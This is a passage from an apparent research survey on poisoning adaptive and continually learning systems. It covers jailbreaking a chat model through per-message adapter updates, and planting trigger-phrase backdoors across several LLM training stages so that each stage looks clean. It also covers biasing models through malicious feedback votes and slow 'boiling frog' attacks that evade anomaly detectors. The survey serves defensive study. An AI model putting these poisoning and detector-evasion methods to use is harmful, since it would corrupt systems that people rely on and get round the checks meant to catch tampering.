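A model that didn't adapt had an error rate of 43.8 per cent. Under attack, TENT and RPL were much worse than no adaptation, EATA was about the same, and the other four were still clearly better. On ImageNet-C, the model without adaptation had an error rate of 82 per cent, while every adapting model stayed at or below 78 per cent under attack. An operator who expects bad weather and some attackers might still choose to adapt.

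Keeping the current weights secret gave almost no protection. One attack raised TENT's error rate to 73.9 per cent with the copied model and 73.6 per cent with the real one. Timing also made little difference, as concentrating the poison in consecutive batches raised the average error rate under this attack only from 36.3 to 36.8 per cent. The choice of update rule mattered much more. CoTTA and ROID keep a moving average of the weights, which limits the influence of recent queries. Su and colleagues also recommend ignoring inputs on which the model is unsure.

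A general rise in errors is easy to notice, so *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) proposes an attack that makes the model misclassify only inputs carrying a trigger, while its other predictions look normal.

Language models can adapt in a similar way. In *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied a chat service that updates a small add-on to the model, called an adapter, after each user message. Their attacker is an ordinary user who sends 11 messages that lead gradually towards a harmful request, then makes the request. They ran the same 100 sequences on four open models, with and without updates, to separate the effect of learning from the effect of the conversation itself.

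Updates raised the models' average rate of compliance with the final requests from 34 to 47 per cent. When the attacker could sample ten answers and needed only one to succeed, updates raised the rate from 44 to 66 per cent. Most of this increase disappeared if the service answered the attacker's messages but updated on other text. For one model, Feng and colleagues also deleted the conversation and kept only the updated adapter. At least one of ten answers then complied in 35 per cent of cases, compared with 5 per cent for the original model.

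The order of the messages also mattered. In their ten-answer test, updating added an average of 22 percentage points with the messages in the original order, 19 with the first 11 shuffled and 9 with them reversed.

The attacker in this study writes all the messages in advance and doesn't react to the model. The service discards the adapter when the session ends, so the attack affects nobody else's conversations. That makes it more like a stronger jailbreak (a way of getting a model to break its safety rules) than like poisoning a shared filter. A separate safety model that screened each message flagged all 100 sequences before the final request.

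### Poisoning successive stages of training

Developers usually train a language model in stages. They start with *pre-training* on a large body of text, then use *supervised fine-tuning* to teach the model to imitate good answers. Next, *preference training* uses pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. DPO adjusts the model directly from these pairs. Another approach trains a reward model on the pairs, then uses PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Each stage's data can come from a different supplier.

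Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, tested attacks that poison more than one of these stages. They trained four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The attackers wanted to plant a backdoor that would make the model answer harmful requests if they contained a certain phrase and refuse them otherwise.

Fine-tuning alone was easy to poison. The training data included 4,500 examples of refusals, and altering 90 of them (2 per cent) made the model comply with over 90 per cent of harmful requests that contained the trigger phrase. Clean preference training, with either method, then brought that rate back to nearly zero. A developer who tested only the finished model would conclude that the backdoor was gone.

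The results changed when the attackers also poisoned the preference data. These are the figures for the smallest model, trained with DPO:

| Refusal examples poisoned | Preference pairs poisoned | Harmful requests answered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |
| None | 2% | 100% |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that splitting a fixed poisoning budget of 1.5 per cent between the stages works better than using it all in one. This is weak evidence that splitting reduces the amount of poison needed. The percentages refer to two different data sets, so their sum doesn't give a number of examples, and the gain over poisoning DPO alone is about 7 points. Most of the effect also comes from the last stage, since poisoning the preference data succeeds on its own.

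The PPO results support their case better. Poisoning 5 per cent of the preference pairs achieved almost nothing by itself, as did poisoning only the fine-tuning data, but the two together largely succeeded on the larger models. The attack failed on the smallest model even when the attackers poisoned 10 per cent of the pairs. Clean preference training apparently left part of the original backdoor in the larger models, and the poisoned reward model could bring it back. A developer who checks each stage for poison separately may therefore find nothing dangerous, which Sanderson and colleagues call the *single-attacker illusion*.

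The strong results all come from attackers who use the same phrase at every stage, which in practice means one attacker or several who cooperate. When two independent attackers used different phrases, their attacks didn't strengthen each other. The model responded to a request containing both phrases much as if only the later attacker's phrase were there. With PPO, the first attacker's phrase had no measurable effect and the second's had almost none.

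In experiments with a third stage, clean DPO between poisoned fine-tuning and poisoned PPO largely removed the first backdoor, and the poisoned reward model did not restore it. A backdoor planted during DPO survived PPO with a poisoned reward model.

In control terms, this attack has two or three time steps, and the attackers choose every input without looking at the model. It resembles several rounds of batch poisoning more than steering a learner. An attacker who could test the model between stages might do better, but the experiments don't include such an attacker.

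### Poisoning through user feedback

Many chatbots let users mark an answer as good or bad. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, asked whether a single user could exploit these votes. Because the attacker can't write the model's answers, they phrase a question so that the model sometimes gives the answer they want, then approve that answer and reject the others. This resembles the attacks on reward signals described earlier, except that the reward signal here is a vote on a whole answer.

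The researchers simulated the votes and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 examples, of which 200 came from the attacker. They asked it multiple-choice questions about an animal that doesn't exist. The model chose the attacker's false description 65 per cent of the time, up from 5 per cent. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34 to 81 per cent. The number of malicious votes mattered more than their share. Even 100 of them among 10,000 ordinary ones produced a rate of 73 per cent.

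The attack was much weaker when the model had to write its own answers. False facts hardly appeared in most tests, and appeared in only 16 per cent of answers when the attacker supplied 5,000 of 10,000 votes. Insecure programming habits were easier to teach, and appeared in 60 per cent of solutions after the usual 200 votes. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to replace what it knows. They also call the results with DPO comparable to those with their main training method, but for DPO they report only 11 per cent in multiple-choice questions and 5 per cent in written answers.

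All of these experiments train the model once on votes collected beforehand. A provider that retrains every few weeks would let the attacker test each new version and vote again, but none of the experiments in this study include that case.

Some theory exists for this setting, though for a far simpler learner. Bose and colleagues applied their limit on the damage from adaptive poisoning to a reward model that learns from helpfulness ratings. This reward model is a weighted sum of features from a fixed language model.

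Recommendation systems also learn from approval. *The Like Trap* (2026) attacks a system that uses similarity to recommend posts to users who are language-model agents. The attack uses 200 poisoned posts in five stages. In the experiment, the agents mostly liked posts from the first two stages during the first 100 rounds. Posts from the third stage appeared between rounds 50 and 150, and posts from the fifth mainly after round 100. The record of likes is what changes over time, so the attacker needs no gradients or access to a model's weights.

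### Learning from live data in practice

According to Hillel and colleagues, providers of language models periodically update them with feedback from ordinary users. These updates are less frequent than updates after every example or batch, so providers have time to filter the data.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes one production system, in which developers improved a conversational model over a series of versions. They trained other models to predict whether users would continue a conversation or give a thumbs-up, but decided against using these predictions directly as rewards. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and polite goodbyes are common, so a model trained on that signal would learn to flatter. The developers used the predictions only as extra scores for ranking candidate answers, so a malicious user's votes would have less direct influence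 than in the experiments of Hillel and colleagues. Neither paper estimates how many deployed systems learn from users, or how often they update.

Harmful feedback occurs in real conversations. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found a user in existing chat logs who responded positively when a model gave answers that broke its safety rules. Training on those logs without filtering them would reward such answers. The user may just have been pleased with the answers, so this is evidence of contaminated data, not of a deliberate attack on training.

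The Tay, Gmail and VirusTotal cases described at the beginning are closer to deliberate attacks on live systems, but it is unclear from the published descriptions whether any of the attackers adjusted later inputs based on what the system had learned from earlier ones.

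## Can a continual learner be made to forget a chosen task?

A continual learner is meant to stay accurate on earlier tasks as it learns new ones, but neural networks do this badly. Training on a new task changes weights that the old tasks relied on, and accuracy on an old task can collapse, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. This happens without an attacker because tasks differ, but several groups have tried to cause it on purpose.

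Suppose the shop trains its filter on kettle reviews in January, toaster reviews in February, and reviews of a different product each month after that. By February the kettle seller can no longer change the kettle data, but fake toaster reviews might still make the filter forget how to detect fake kettle reviews.

### Two ways to protect old tasks

The first protection is a penalty on changing weights that matter to earlier tasks. While training on a new task, the learner minimises

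$$L_{\text{new}}(w) + \lambda \sum_i I_i\,(w_i - w_i^*)^2$$

where $w^*$ holds the weights after the previous task, $I_i$ measures how important weight $i$ was to the old tasks, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best-known version, *elastic weight consolidation* (EWC), calculates $I_i$ as the squared derivative of the old task's loss with respect to that weight. Online EWC and *synaptic intelligence* (SI) calculate the importance differently.

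The second protection is *replay*, which mixes examples from earlier tasks into the training data for each new one. Some learners store real examples in a buffer. Others train a second network to generate imitations of the old data and label them with the previous version of the classifier. When training on task $\tau$, a common method of this second kind, *deep generative replay*, gives the new data a weight of $1/\tau$ and the generated data a weight of $1 - 1/\tau$.

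### How poison gets past the penalty

At the minimum of the penalised loss, each weight has moved by

$$w_i - w_i^* = -\frac{1}{2\lambda I_i}\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{new}}}{\partial w_i}$$

If the old task's loss started at its minimum, it rises roughly with the square of these movements. The penalty discourages movement, but equally for clean and poisoned data.

Suppose a model has one weight, $w$. Its best value is 0 for the old task and 0.5 for the clean examples of the new task, and $\lambda I = 2$. The new task's loss is $\tfrac12(w-m)^2$, where $m$ is the average target of the new examples. With the penalty added, the learner settles at $w = m/5$, which is 0.1 on clean data. If an attacker sets the target to 20 in 5 per cent of the new examples, $m$ rises to 1.475 and the weight settles at 0.295. The old task's loss is then almost nine times as large as without the attack. A penalty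 ten times stronger would keep the weight at 0.036, but the learner would then learn hardly anything from clean data.

The formula also lets a weight with $I_i = 0$ change freely. This doesn't hurt performance on the old task's ordinary examples, which didn't depend on the weight, but an attacker who can alter the test examples may be able to exploit the change.

### False memories

*Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners* (Umer, Dawson and Polikar, 2020) describes a backdoor attack on EWC. The learner was trained on five tasks made from handwritten digits, and the attacker wanted it to fail on the first. The attacker could see the training data of later tasks but not the model. In one or more of those tasks, the attacker stamped a small grey square on 1 per cent of the images and gave them a false label.

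In one version, each later task shuffled the pixels in its own fixed way. Accuracy on the first task was 97.8 per cent without an attack. When the attacker poisoned all four later tasks and half the test images carried the square, accuracy fell to 68.6 per cent, which implies that the learner got only about 39 per cent of the marked images right. Poisoning only the last task had much less effect, with an implied accuracy of 85 per cent on marked images. In a second version, each task was to tell two digits apart, and the implied accuracy on marked images was about 54 per cent however many tasks the attacker poisoned.

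On images without the square, however, the learner remembered the first task as well as ever, scoring 98.0 per cent after the strongest attack on the shuffled digits. This is probably because the corner of an ordinary digit image is black, so the weights attached to those pixels have no importance to the first task, and EWC lets them change. The attack would be enough for a kettle seller who can put a trigger phrase into every paid review, but it wouldn't help a rival who wants the filter to miss everyone's fake kettle reviews.

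Umer and colleagues also argue that EWC preserves the backdoor along with everything else the model has learned. That is plausible, but they never checked whether the backdoor survives a later clean task, because the last task in all their tests was among the poisoned ones.

In *Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models*, Umer and Polikar (2021) replaced the square with a frame too faint to see and poisoned 1 per cent of every later task. They tested the attack on three penalty methods and two kinds of generative replay. On rotated digits, accuracy on the first task fell from 87–97 per cent to 10–12 per cent, while the other tasks were almost unaffected. The test put the frame on every first-task image except the zeros, so a score of 10 per cent means that the learner classified nearly all the framed images as zeros. There are no results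 for first-task images without the frame under this attack.

Replay made the attack harder in one respect. To counter the clean images the learner kept generating, the attacker had to obtain images from the target task, mark them, and slip them into later tasks.

### Forgetting ordinary examples

In *PACOL*, Liu and Ditzler (2023) tried to cause real forgetting, which they measured on unaltered test images. Their simplest attack adds mislabelled images from the target task to later tasks. In the shop, mislabelled kettle reviews would appear during toaster month, and somebody might notice them.

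PACOL avoids this by making small changes to the later task's own images and leaving their labels correct. It looks for altered images $X'$ that push the weights in the same way as the mislabelled ones:

$$\min_{X'} \; \text{dist}\Big(\nabla_w L(X', y_{\text{new}}),\; \nabla_w L(X_{\text{old}}, y_{\text{false}})\Big)$$

The white-box attacker knows the current weights and has the target task's training data. The black-box attacker knows neither the network's weights nor its architecture, but trains a substitute model on a separate sample from the target task. The table gives accuracy on the first of five tasks when the attacker poisoned 5 per cent of the data in the last two.

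| Learner and data | No attack | PACOL, white-box | PACOL, black-box | False labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EWC, rotated digits | 63.2% | 55.7% | 59.6% | 33.0% |
| Online EWC, rotated digits | 64.8% | 52.3% | 59.2% | 32.4% |
| SI, rotated digits | 54.5% | 42.4% | 47.0% | 21.4% |
| Generative replay, rotated digits | 93.3% | 83.4% | 87.0% | 16.5% |
| Generative replay, pairs of digits | 87.1% | 65.7% | 63.7% | 4.3% |
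| Generative replay, pairs of house numbers | 71.0% | 59.8% | 58.8% | 14.7% |

So an attacker can damage a chosen task from a distance, though PACOL's effect is moderate. The black-box result for EWC is within the margin of error. On CIFAR-10 photographs, each attack lowered accuracy by less than 2 points when 1 per cent of the data was poisoned. With SI, the damage also spread to the second task, which lost about 6 points.

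False labels do far more harm, but some of that harm comes from the learner learning to give the opposite answer rather than forgetting the task. A learner that had forgotten how to tell two digits apart would be right half the time, whereas this one scored 4.3 per cent.

PACOL's supposed advantage is that its images are hard to detect. On a pair of digits, a filter that removed the 5 per cent of images furthest from their class average caught 98 per cent of the mislabelled images but only 8 per cent of PACOL's, barely more than random removal would. But on photographs, another standard filter, which works on the network's internal features, caught 58 per cent of PACOL's images and 53 per cent of the mislabelled ones.

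### An attack without the old data

These attacks on ordinary examples need data from the task they target. *BrainWash* (Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues, 2023) removes that requirement. Its attacker has the learner's current weights and the data for its next task, but doesn't know which penalty method the learner uses.

The attacker first reconstructs stand-ins for the old data from the model. It adjusts arbitrary images until the model confidently assigns them to the old classes, while keeping them smooth and consistent with the statistics that the network stored during training. It then adds noise to the new task's images so that training on them raises the model's loss on the reconstructed images. Calculating the effect of a full training run would take too long, so the attacker simulates a single gradient step from the current weights, which makes the attack greedy. The reconstructions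 worked about as well in the attack as real old data.

A *reckless* attacker wants only to make the learner forget, while a *cautious* one also tries to keep accuracy on the new task high to avoid suspicion. The next table shows EWC's average loss of accuracy on earlier tasks, in points, when the attacker altered every image in the last task. The noise limit is given as a share of the brightness range.

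| Data | Noise limit | No attack | Random noise | Cautious | Reckless | New-task accuracy: no attack / cautious |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 0.1 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 9.5 | 12.6 | 68.3% / 58.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 0.3 | 5.2 | 12.2 | 24.7 | 29.1 | 68.3% / 42.2% |
| miniImageNet, 10 tasks | 0.1 | 3.9 | 1.5 | 15.0 | 23.1 | 56.8% / 42.5% |
| tinyImageNet, 20 tasks | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.7 | 5.8 | 7.1 | 53.0% / 39.2% |

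At the lower limit, random noise did almost nothing, so the planning matters. At the higher limit, random noise alone did much of the damage. With one of the other penalty methods on CIFAR-100, it even caused more forgetting than the reckless attack (25.5 points against 21.6). The new task still lost 10 to 26 points under the cautious attack in these tests, and a shop that checked its new toaster filter would notice the drop.

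Raising the penalty only slightly weakened the attack and made the learner much worse overall, as the one-weight example would suggest.

BrainWash targets all earlier tasks together. An attacker could presumably reconstruct data for just one of them and protect the rest, but Abbasi and colleagues didn't test this. Their results show that an attacker can cause forgetting without the old data, but leave open whether such an attacker can also choose what the learner forgets.

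| Attack | Access needed | Data altered | What the learner gets wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backdoor | Later tasks' data; against replay, also target-task images | 1% of one to four later tasks | Marked examples of a chosen task |
| False labels | Target-task images | 1–5% of two later tasks | Ordinary examples of a chosen task |
| PACOL | Target-task images, later tasks' data, and the model or a substitute | 1–5% of two later tasks | Ordinary examples of a chosen task |
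| BrainWash | The current model and the next task's data | Usually all of the next task | Ordinary examples of all earlier tasks |

The kettle seller could most easily manage the first two. Old kettle reviews are public, while the filter's weights are not.

### What a defender can guarantee

*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* asks when a learner can still converge on a good model if an attacker poisons $K$ of its $T$ tasks, each time adding a change $\eta_t$ with an average squared size of at most $M$. The defender chooses a matrix $H_t$ that sets how strongly the penalty holds the weights in each direction. Their zero-sum game at each task is:

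$$\min_{H_t}\; \max_{\eta_t}\; \mathcal{R}_t(w_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\,\|\eta_t\|^2 \le M$$

Here $\mathcal{R}_t$ is the learner's excess loss over all tasks so far, compared with the best single model. The attacker knows the current model and data. The outcome depends on how $K$ and $M$ grow with $T$, and on whether the changes are consistent shifts or only scatter:

| Tasks poisoned | Budget $M$ per task | Type of change | Result |
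| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A fixed share of all tasks | Any | Shift | No guarantee |
| A fixed share of all tasks | Grows at least as fast as $T$ | Scatter | No guarantee |
| A fixed share of all tasks | Grows more slowly than $T$ | Scatter | Converges |
| A fixed number | Any | Either | Converges, with detection |

The proof of the first two rows uses a learner with one weight and one example $y_t$ per task, which updates by

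$$w_t = c_t\,w_{t-1} + (1-c_t)(y_t + \eta_t)$$

This is the running mean again, with a stronger penalty making $c_t$ larger. If the attacker adds the same $\Delta$ every time, the learner either forgets its starting error and ends up wrong by $\Delta$, or keeps its starting error. If the attacker adds only scatter, averaging over $T$ tasks divides its variance by at most $T$, which doesn't help when $M$ grows as fast as $T$.

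The abstract says that no defence succeeds in these cases, but the theorem covers only learners with this form of penalty, and its proof assumes that every task is poisoned. It doesn't show that no defence works when only one task in ten is poisoned.

**Rare attacks.** When a model's weights jump, the learner can't determine whether the new task is poisoned or is a clean task correcting earlier poison. The *task-to-task verification* defence combines the last two updates so that the influence of all earlier tasks cancels out. This gives a score that, for a model with one weight, is proportional to the difference between the last two tasks' target values for that weight. If the score is unusually high, the learner discards both tasks.

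The convergence result bounds the expected squared error of the final weights by a term of order $K^2/(\epsilon T)$, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted chance of a false alarm. If the number of poisoned tasks $K$ doubles, the number of tasks $T$ must quadruple to keep the same bound. The proof assumes a linear model with squared loss, the same correct weights for every task, an attacker who changes only the labels, and enough tasks that carry information about each weight.

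The procedure as printed may miss a poisoned task when an attacker poisons several in a row. Identical shifts in two neighbouring tasks cancel out in the score, and after an alarm the learner needs two more tasks before it can calculate the score again. If an attacker poisoned three tasks in a row identically, the first would raise an alarm, but the second and third would match each other. The next clean task would raise another alarm, and the learner would discard the third poisoned task but keep the second. The experiments poisoned 10 of 100 tasks at random, which produces such a run only about 7 per cent of the time. In those tests, on two sets of photographs, the defence detected every attack, and accuracy stayed close to its level without an attack.

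The full method's memory use is a practical problem. It stores about $3p^2$ numbers for a model with $p$ weights, or roughly $4 \times 10^{14}$ for ResNet-18. An approximation reduces this to a small multiple of $p$.

When attacks are frequent but bounded, nearly every task may contain some noise, and discarding suspicious tasks would leave almost nothing to learn from. The attacker's best plan is to concentrate its noise in the directions to which the model is most sensitive. The second defence strengthens the penalty in those directions, so that no single one dominates the error. For a fixed $M$, the proven error bounds shrink in proportion to $1/T$ with or without this defence, so it reduces the error but doesn't make it fall at a faster rate. This result assumes that the model is linear, that the data of all tasks vary along the same directions, and that the set of vulnerable directions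 never changes.

The linear results aren't really about forgetting, because the correct weights are the same for every task. In the shop, they would describe a filter that sees kettle reviews every month while an attacker keeps it from ever becoming accurate. They don't show how to protect the filter's accuracy on kettle reviews while it learns about toasters.

### Does replay protect the learner or spread the poison?

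Replaying clean examples should counteract the poison, and sometimes it does. In the photograph tests of *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, a learner that replayed stored examples withstood rare, shifted attacks better than plain EWC. But it did much worse than EWC when the attacker frequently added carefully aimed noise to the data. The paper's explanation is that the replay learner has no penalty to stop the noise from moving its most sensitive weights.

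Liu and Ditzler conclude that generative replay is more vulnerable than penalty methods. Their figures for false labels support this: poisoning 1 per cent of the last two tasks lowered the replay learner's accuracy on rotated digits by 44 points, compared with 2 to 11 points for the penalty methods. Under PACOL the drops were similar, although the attacker could make larger changes to the images against the penalty methods. The replay learner was still much more accurate under PACOL than the penalty learners were without any attack. The replay and penalty learners used different networks, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the method.

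The few false labels had a surprisingly large effect. By the fifth task, correctly labelled imitations of the first task outweigh the false examples by about 100 to 1, if the generator reproduces the earlier tasks equally often. Perhaps the network learned to classify real images differently from imitations. The only real first-task images in the later tasks had false labels, so the network may have applied those labels to the test images, which were also real. If this explanation is right, replaying real examples from a buffer should resist the attack better than replaying imitations from a generator.

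But a buffer can itself be attacked. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) points out that stored examples persist between updates, so corrupting them once affects all later training. Its attacker can write to the buffer but can't see the model, and flips the label of every stored example. The test flips the labels again each time the learner rebuilds the buffer, so it is closer to a lasting break-in than a single one. *Amnesia* (2026) also proposes an attack through replay. Learners that store no examples avoid this risk, but *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* is about attacks on those learners.

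*Backdoor Attacks on Contrastive Continual Learning for IoT Systems* (2026) describes replay as a core amplifier of poison in learners that group similar examples together. It recommends checking stored examples before reusing them, and replaying old or untrusted ones less often. It also suggests occasionally resetting parts of the network, so that the learner deliberately forgets a little and malicious patterns don't persist indefinitely.

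## Is a sequential attack cheaper or harder to detect than a one-shot attack?

Poisoning all four later tasks harmed a continual learner more than poisoning one, but it also took four times as much altered data. Many comparisons between one-shot and gradual attacks have this flaw. A fair comparison needs two equally good learners and a single measure of the attacker's effort. The running mean used earlier is simple enough to compare the attacks exactly. The next three subsections do this with new calculations that don't come from any of the papers.

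### The price of a shift

Suppose the attacker adds $u_j$ to the number that arrives $j$ steps before the end of the stream. With learning rate $\eta$, the final mean moves by

$$\delta = \eta \sum_{j \ge 0} (1-\eta)^j u_j$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the squared changes must then add up to at least

$$\sum_j u_j^2 \;\ge\; \frac{\delta^2}{\eta^2\sum_j (1-\eta)^{2j}} \;=\; \Big(\frac{2}{\eta}-1\Big)\,\delta^2$$

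With $\eta = 0.01$, the plan with the smallest sum of squared changes is the one found earlier, in which the changes start close to zero and grow by about 1 per cent a step. That sum is $199\,\delta^2$.

A batch attacker faces an ordinary average of $n$ numbers. Adding $\delta$ to every number shifts the average by $\delta$ with the smallest possible sum of squared changes, $n\delta^2$. The sequential attacker needs the same sum when $n = 2/\eta - 1 = 199$. This is the right size for the comparison because an average of 199 independent numbers has exactly the same random error as a running mean with a learning rate of 0.01. When the two learners are equally accurate, then, attacking sequentially does not reduce the sum of squared changes the attacker needs.

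The result holds for any learner whose output is a fixed weighted sum of its data. To move such an output by $k$ standard errors, an attacker must make changes to the data whose squares sum to at least $k^2$ times the variance of a single clean number, whatever the weights are.

Holding the running mean at $\delta$ adds an average of $\delta^2$ per number to the attack cost, so the total doubles after another 199 numbers. The batch attacker's cost doesn't increase until the learner retrains on fresh data.

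### How much a detector could learn

Suppose the clean numbers follow a bell curve with a variance of 1, and the defender knows that their mean is 0. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures how much evidence of tampering the altered data contain on average. For a number shifted by $u$, it is $u^2/2$ nats, where one nat multiplies the odds of tampering by about 2.7. The total evidence is therefore half the sum of squared changes, so the attack with the smallest sum is also the hardest to detect.

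Moving the mean by 0.1 gives the defender at least 1 nat of evidence. A test that raises a false alarm 5 per cent of the time would catch this attack about 41 per cent of the time. Holding the mean there adds only 0.005 nats per number, but after 1,000 more numbers the total is 6 nats, and the same kind of test would catch the attack 97 per cent of the time. These detection rates are for the best possible tests, which require the defender to know the attacker's plan.

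An attacker who watches the stream and reacts to it also can't raise the expected final mean by 0.1 with less than 1 nat. But reacting helps an attacker who can choose when to exploit the learner, because a running mean with this learning rate fluctuates by about 0.07 even on clean data and is above 0.1 about 8 per cent of the time. A kettle seller who needs the filter to make one particular mistake could wait for such a moment without altering any data.

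### The measure of cost matters

Squared changes are only one way to measure the attacker's cost, and Zhu also suggests counting the altered examples. For a shift of 0.1, the choice of measure changes both the best plan and the comparison:

| What the attacker pays for | Cheapest plan on the stream | Cost | Cheapest plan on a batch of 199 | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squared changes | Small changes that grow towards the end | 1.99 | Add 0.1 to every number | 1.99 |
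| Absolute changes | Add 10 to the last number | 10 | Any increases that total 19.9 | 19.9 |
| Altered numbers, each changed by at most 1 | Alter the last 11 | 11 | Alter any 20 | 20 |

In the second and third rows, the attacker on the stream needs about half as much change, because the last number has a weight of 0.01 in the running mean, nearly twice the 1/199 that every number has in the batch. This advantage depends on the number's position, so an attacker who doesn't know when training stops can't count on it. The single change of 10 would also put that number ten standard deviations from the mean, so the attack that needs the least change by this measure is the easiest to spot.

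Any other advantage has to come from something this example leaves out: a learner that chooses its own data, as a bandit does; nonlinear updates, as in a deep network; or a defender who doesn't know what clean data look like.

### When last week is the standard

Suppose the defender compares each week's 1,000 numbers with the previous week's, and raises an alarm if the average has risen by more than three standard errors. An attacker who adds 0.2 to every number in one week sets off the alarm 93 per cent of the time. An attacker who reaches 0.2 over four weeks, by adding 0.05 to every number in the first week, then 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, has at most a 12 per cent chance of setting off the alarm during those four weeks.

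The slow attack requires larger changes than the one-shot attack, with squared changes of 75 against 40, and leaves more evidence in the data as a whole. It escapes detection only because the defender's baseline shifts with it. A defender who compared the fourth poisoned week with the last clean week would have a 93 per cent chance of noticing.

Security researchers call this a *boiling frog* attack, after the tale of a frog that doesn't notice its water slowly heating up. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) tested it on a detector of unusual traffic in a large computer network. The detector uses principal component analysis to find the few patterns that account for most of the variation in the previous week's traffic. It raises an alarm when too much of the current traffic doesn't fit those patterns.

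The attacker plans to put a service out of action by flooding one route through the network with traffic. Beforehand, the attacker sends junk traffic of very uneven volume along that route. The analysis then treats large swings in volume on the route as one of the normal patterns, and the later flood matches that pattern.

The data came from Abilene, a backbone network with 12 sites, with 2,016 measurements a week on each of 54 links. Without poisoning, the detector missed 4 per cent of floods. One week of junk that raised traffic on the route's links by an average of 4 per cent doubled that rate, and a 10 per cent increase raised it to 24 per cent. In both cases, the attacker could see the traffic entering the network and added the most junk when traffic was already heavy. Junk sent at random times was less effective. In the boiling frog version, traffic grew by 5 per cent a week for three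 weeks, after which the attacker had a 50 per cent chance of escaping detection.

The gradual attack worked, but these results don't show that it needs less junk traffic than a one-week attack. If each week's traffic was 5 per cent above the week before, the three weeks of junk add up to about 30 per cent of a normal week's traffic on that route, three times as much as in the one-week attack. Traffic in the third week was also about 16 per cent above normal, so part of the higher success rate may be due to the larger amount of junk in that week. The attacker's one certain gain was that no week looked more than 5 per cent busier than the last.

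Rubinstein and colleagues found that letting the detector use more patterns didn't protect it. Their later paper, *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009), develops a defence.

### A detector that follows its attacker

In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2012, preprint 2010), Kloft and Laskov worked out how fast an attacker can move a simpler detector. The detector rejects any input further than a fixed radius $r$ from the centroid, which is the average of the data it has accepted, and updates the centroid with each input it accepts. The attacker wants the detector to accept a particular malicious input and can only add new data.

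The attacker's best single move is to send a point at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the malicious input. This shifts the centroid and the accepted region slightly, so the next point can lie a little further out. If the detector's memory holds $n$ points and each new point replaces an average one, the centroid follows a running-mean update with learning rate $1/n$, and after $i$ attack points it has moved $i/n$ radii. If the detector keeps all its data, each new point counts for less than the one before, and the centroid moves at most $\ln(1 + i/n)$ radii. In both cases, this greedy attack, which makes the best single move at every step, is also the best attack over the long run.

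The table gives the number of attack points needed if no honest data arrive during the attack. The batch column, which isn't from the paper, assumes that the attacker replaces part of a fixed set of $n$ points all at once, and that the learner first discards every point more than $r$ from the clean centroid.

| Shift of the centroid | One batch of $n$ | Memory of $n$ points | All data kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
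| 0.18 radii | $0.18n$ | $0.18n$ | $0.20n$ |
| 1 radius | $n$ | $n$ | $1.72n$ |
| 3 radii | Impossible | $3n$ | $19.1n$ |

Moving the centroid by up to one radius again takes no less effort with a sequential attack than with a batch attack. Beyond one radius, the batch attack is impossible, because the average of points within one radius of the clean centroid must also lie within that radius. The sequential attack can move the centroid any distance. This is the clearest benefit of acting in sequence, and it depends entirely on the detector measuring each point's distance from a centroid that the attacker is moving.

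Keeping all the data slows the attack greatly, but it also makes the detector slow to follow legitimate changes in the data, which Kloft and Laskov regard as defeating the purpose of online learning. They also tried discarding the stored point most similar to the new one, which they expected to be safer. The attack still progressed at a steady rate, and on data with many dimensions it progressed faster than against the simple rule.

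Honest traffic limits the attack much more. If a share $\nu$ of the incoming points comes from the attacker and the detector goes on accepting the honest ones, the expected shift can never exceed

$$\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

radii. At that distance the honest points pull the centroid back as hard as the attacker pushes it. With 5 per cent of the traffic, the attacker can move it by only 0.053 radii, however long the attack lasts. But a centroid that has moved far enough starts to reject honest points, and the pull weakens. Kloft and Laskov therefore suggest switching off updates when false alarms exceed a set rate. In their tests, 0.5 per cent was high enough not to disturb normal operation.

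They tested the theory on web requests recorded over ten days at a research institute, together with 20 kinds of real attack. To get these attacks accepted, an attacker had to move the centroid by 0.06 to 0.18 radii. According to the formula, this requires controlling 5.5 to 15.2 per cent of all traffic. In a simulation of the hardest case, the attack succeeded when the attacker controlled 16 per cent of traffic and failed at 14 per cent. Poisoning a busy website this way would therefore take a lot of traffic, though poisoning a quiet one might not.

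### Attacks that leave the detector's score unchanged

A defender usually has no clean data to compare with, so the attacker's perturbation cost can be a poor guide to the risk of detection. *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (Tsuboi, Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) replaces that cost with the score a particular detector calculates.

Their setting is the same as in Digge and colleagues' attack on an engineer who designs a controller from recorded data. The defender's score measures how badly the best-fitting linear model predicts each recorded state from the previous one, relative to the expected noise. The attacker intercepts the sensor readings and alters each one as it passes, without knowing the later ones. The alterations must leave the score unchanged whatever the data turn out to be.

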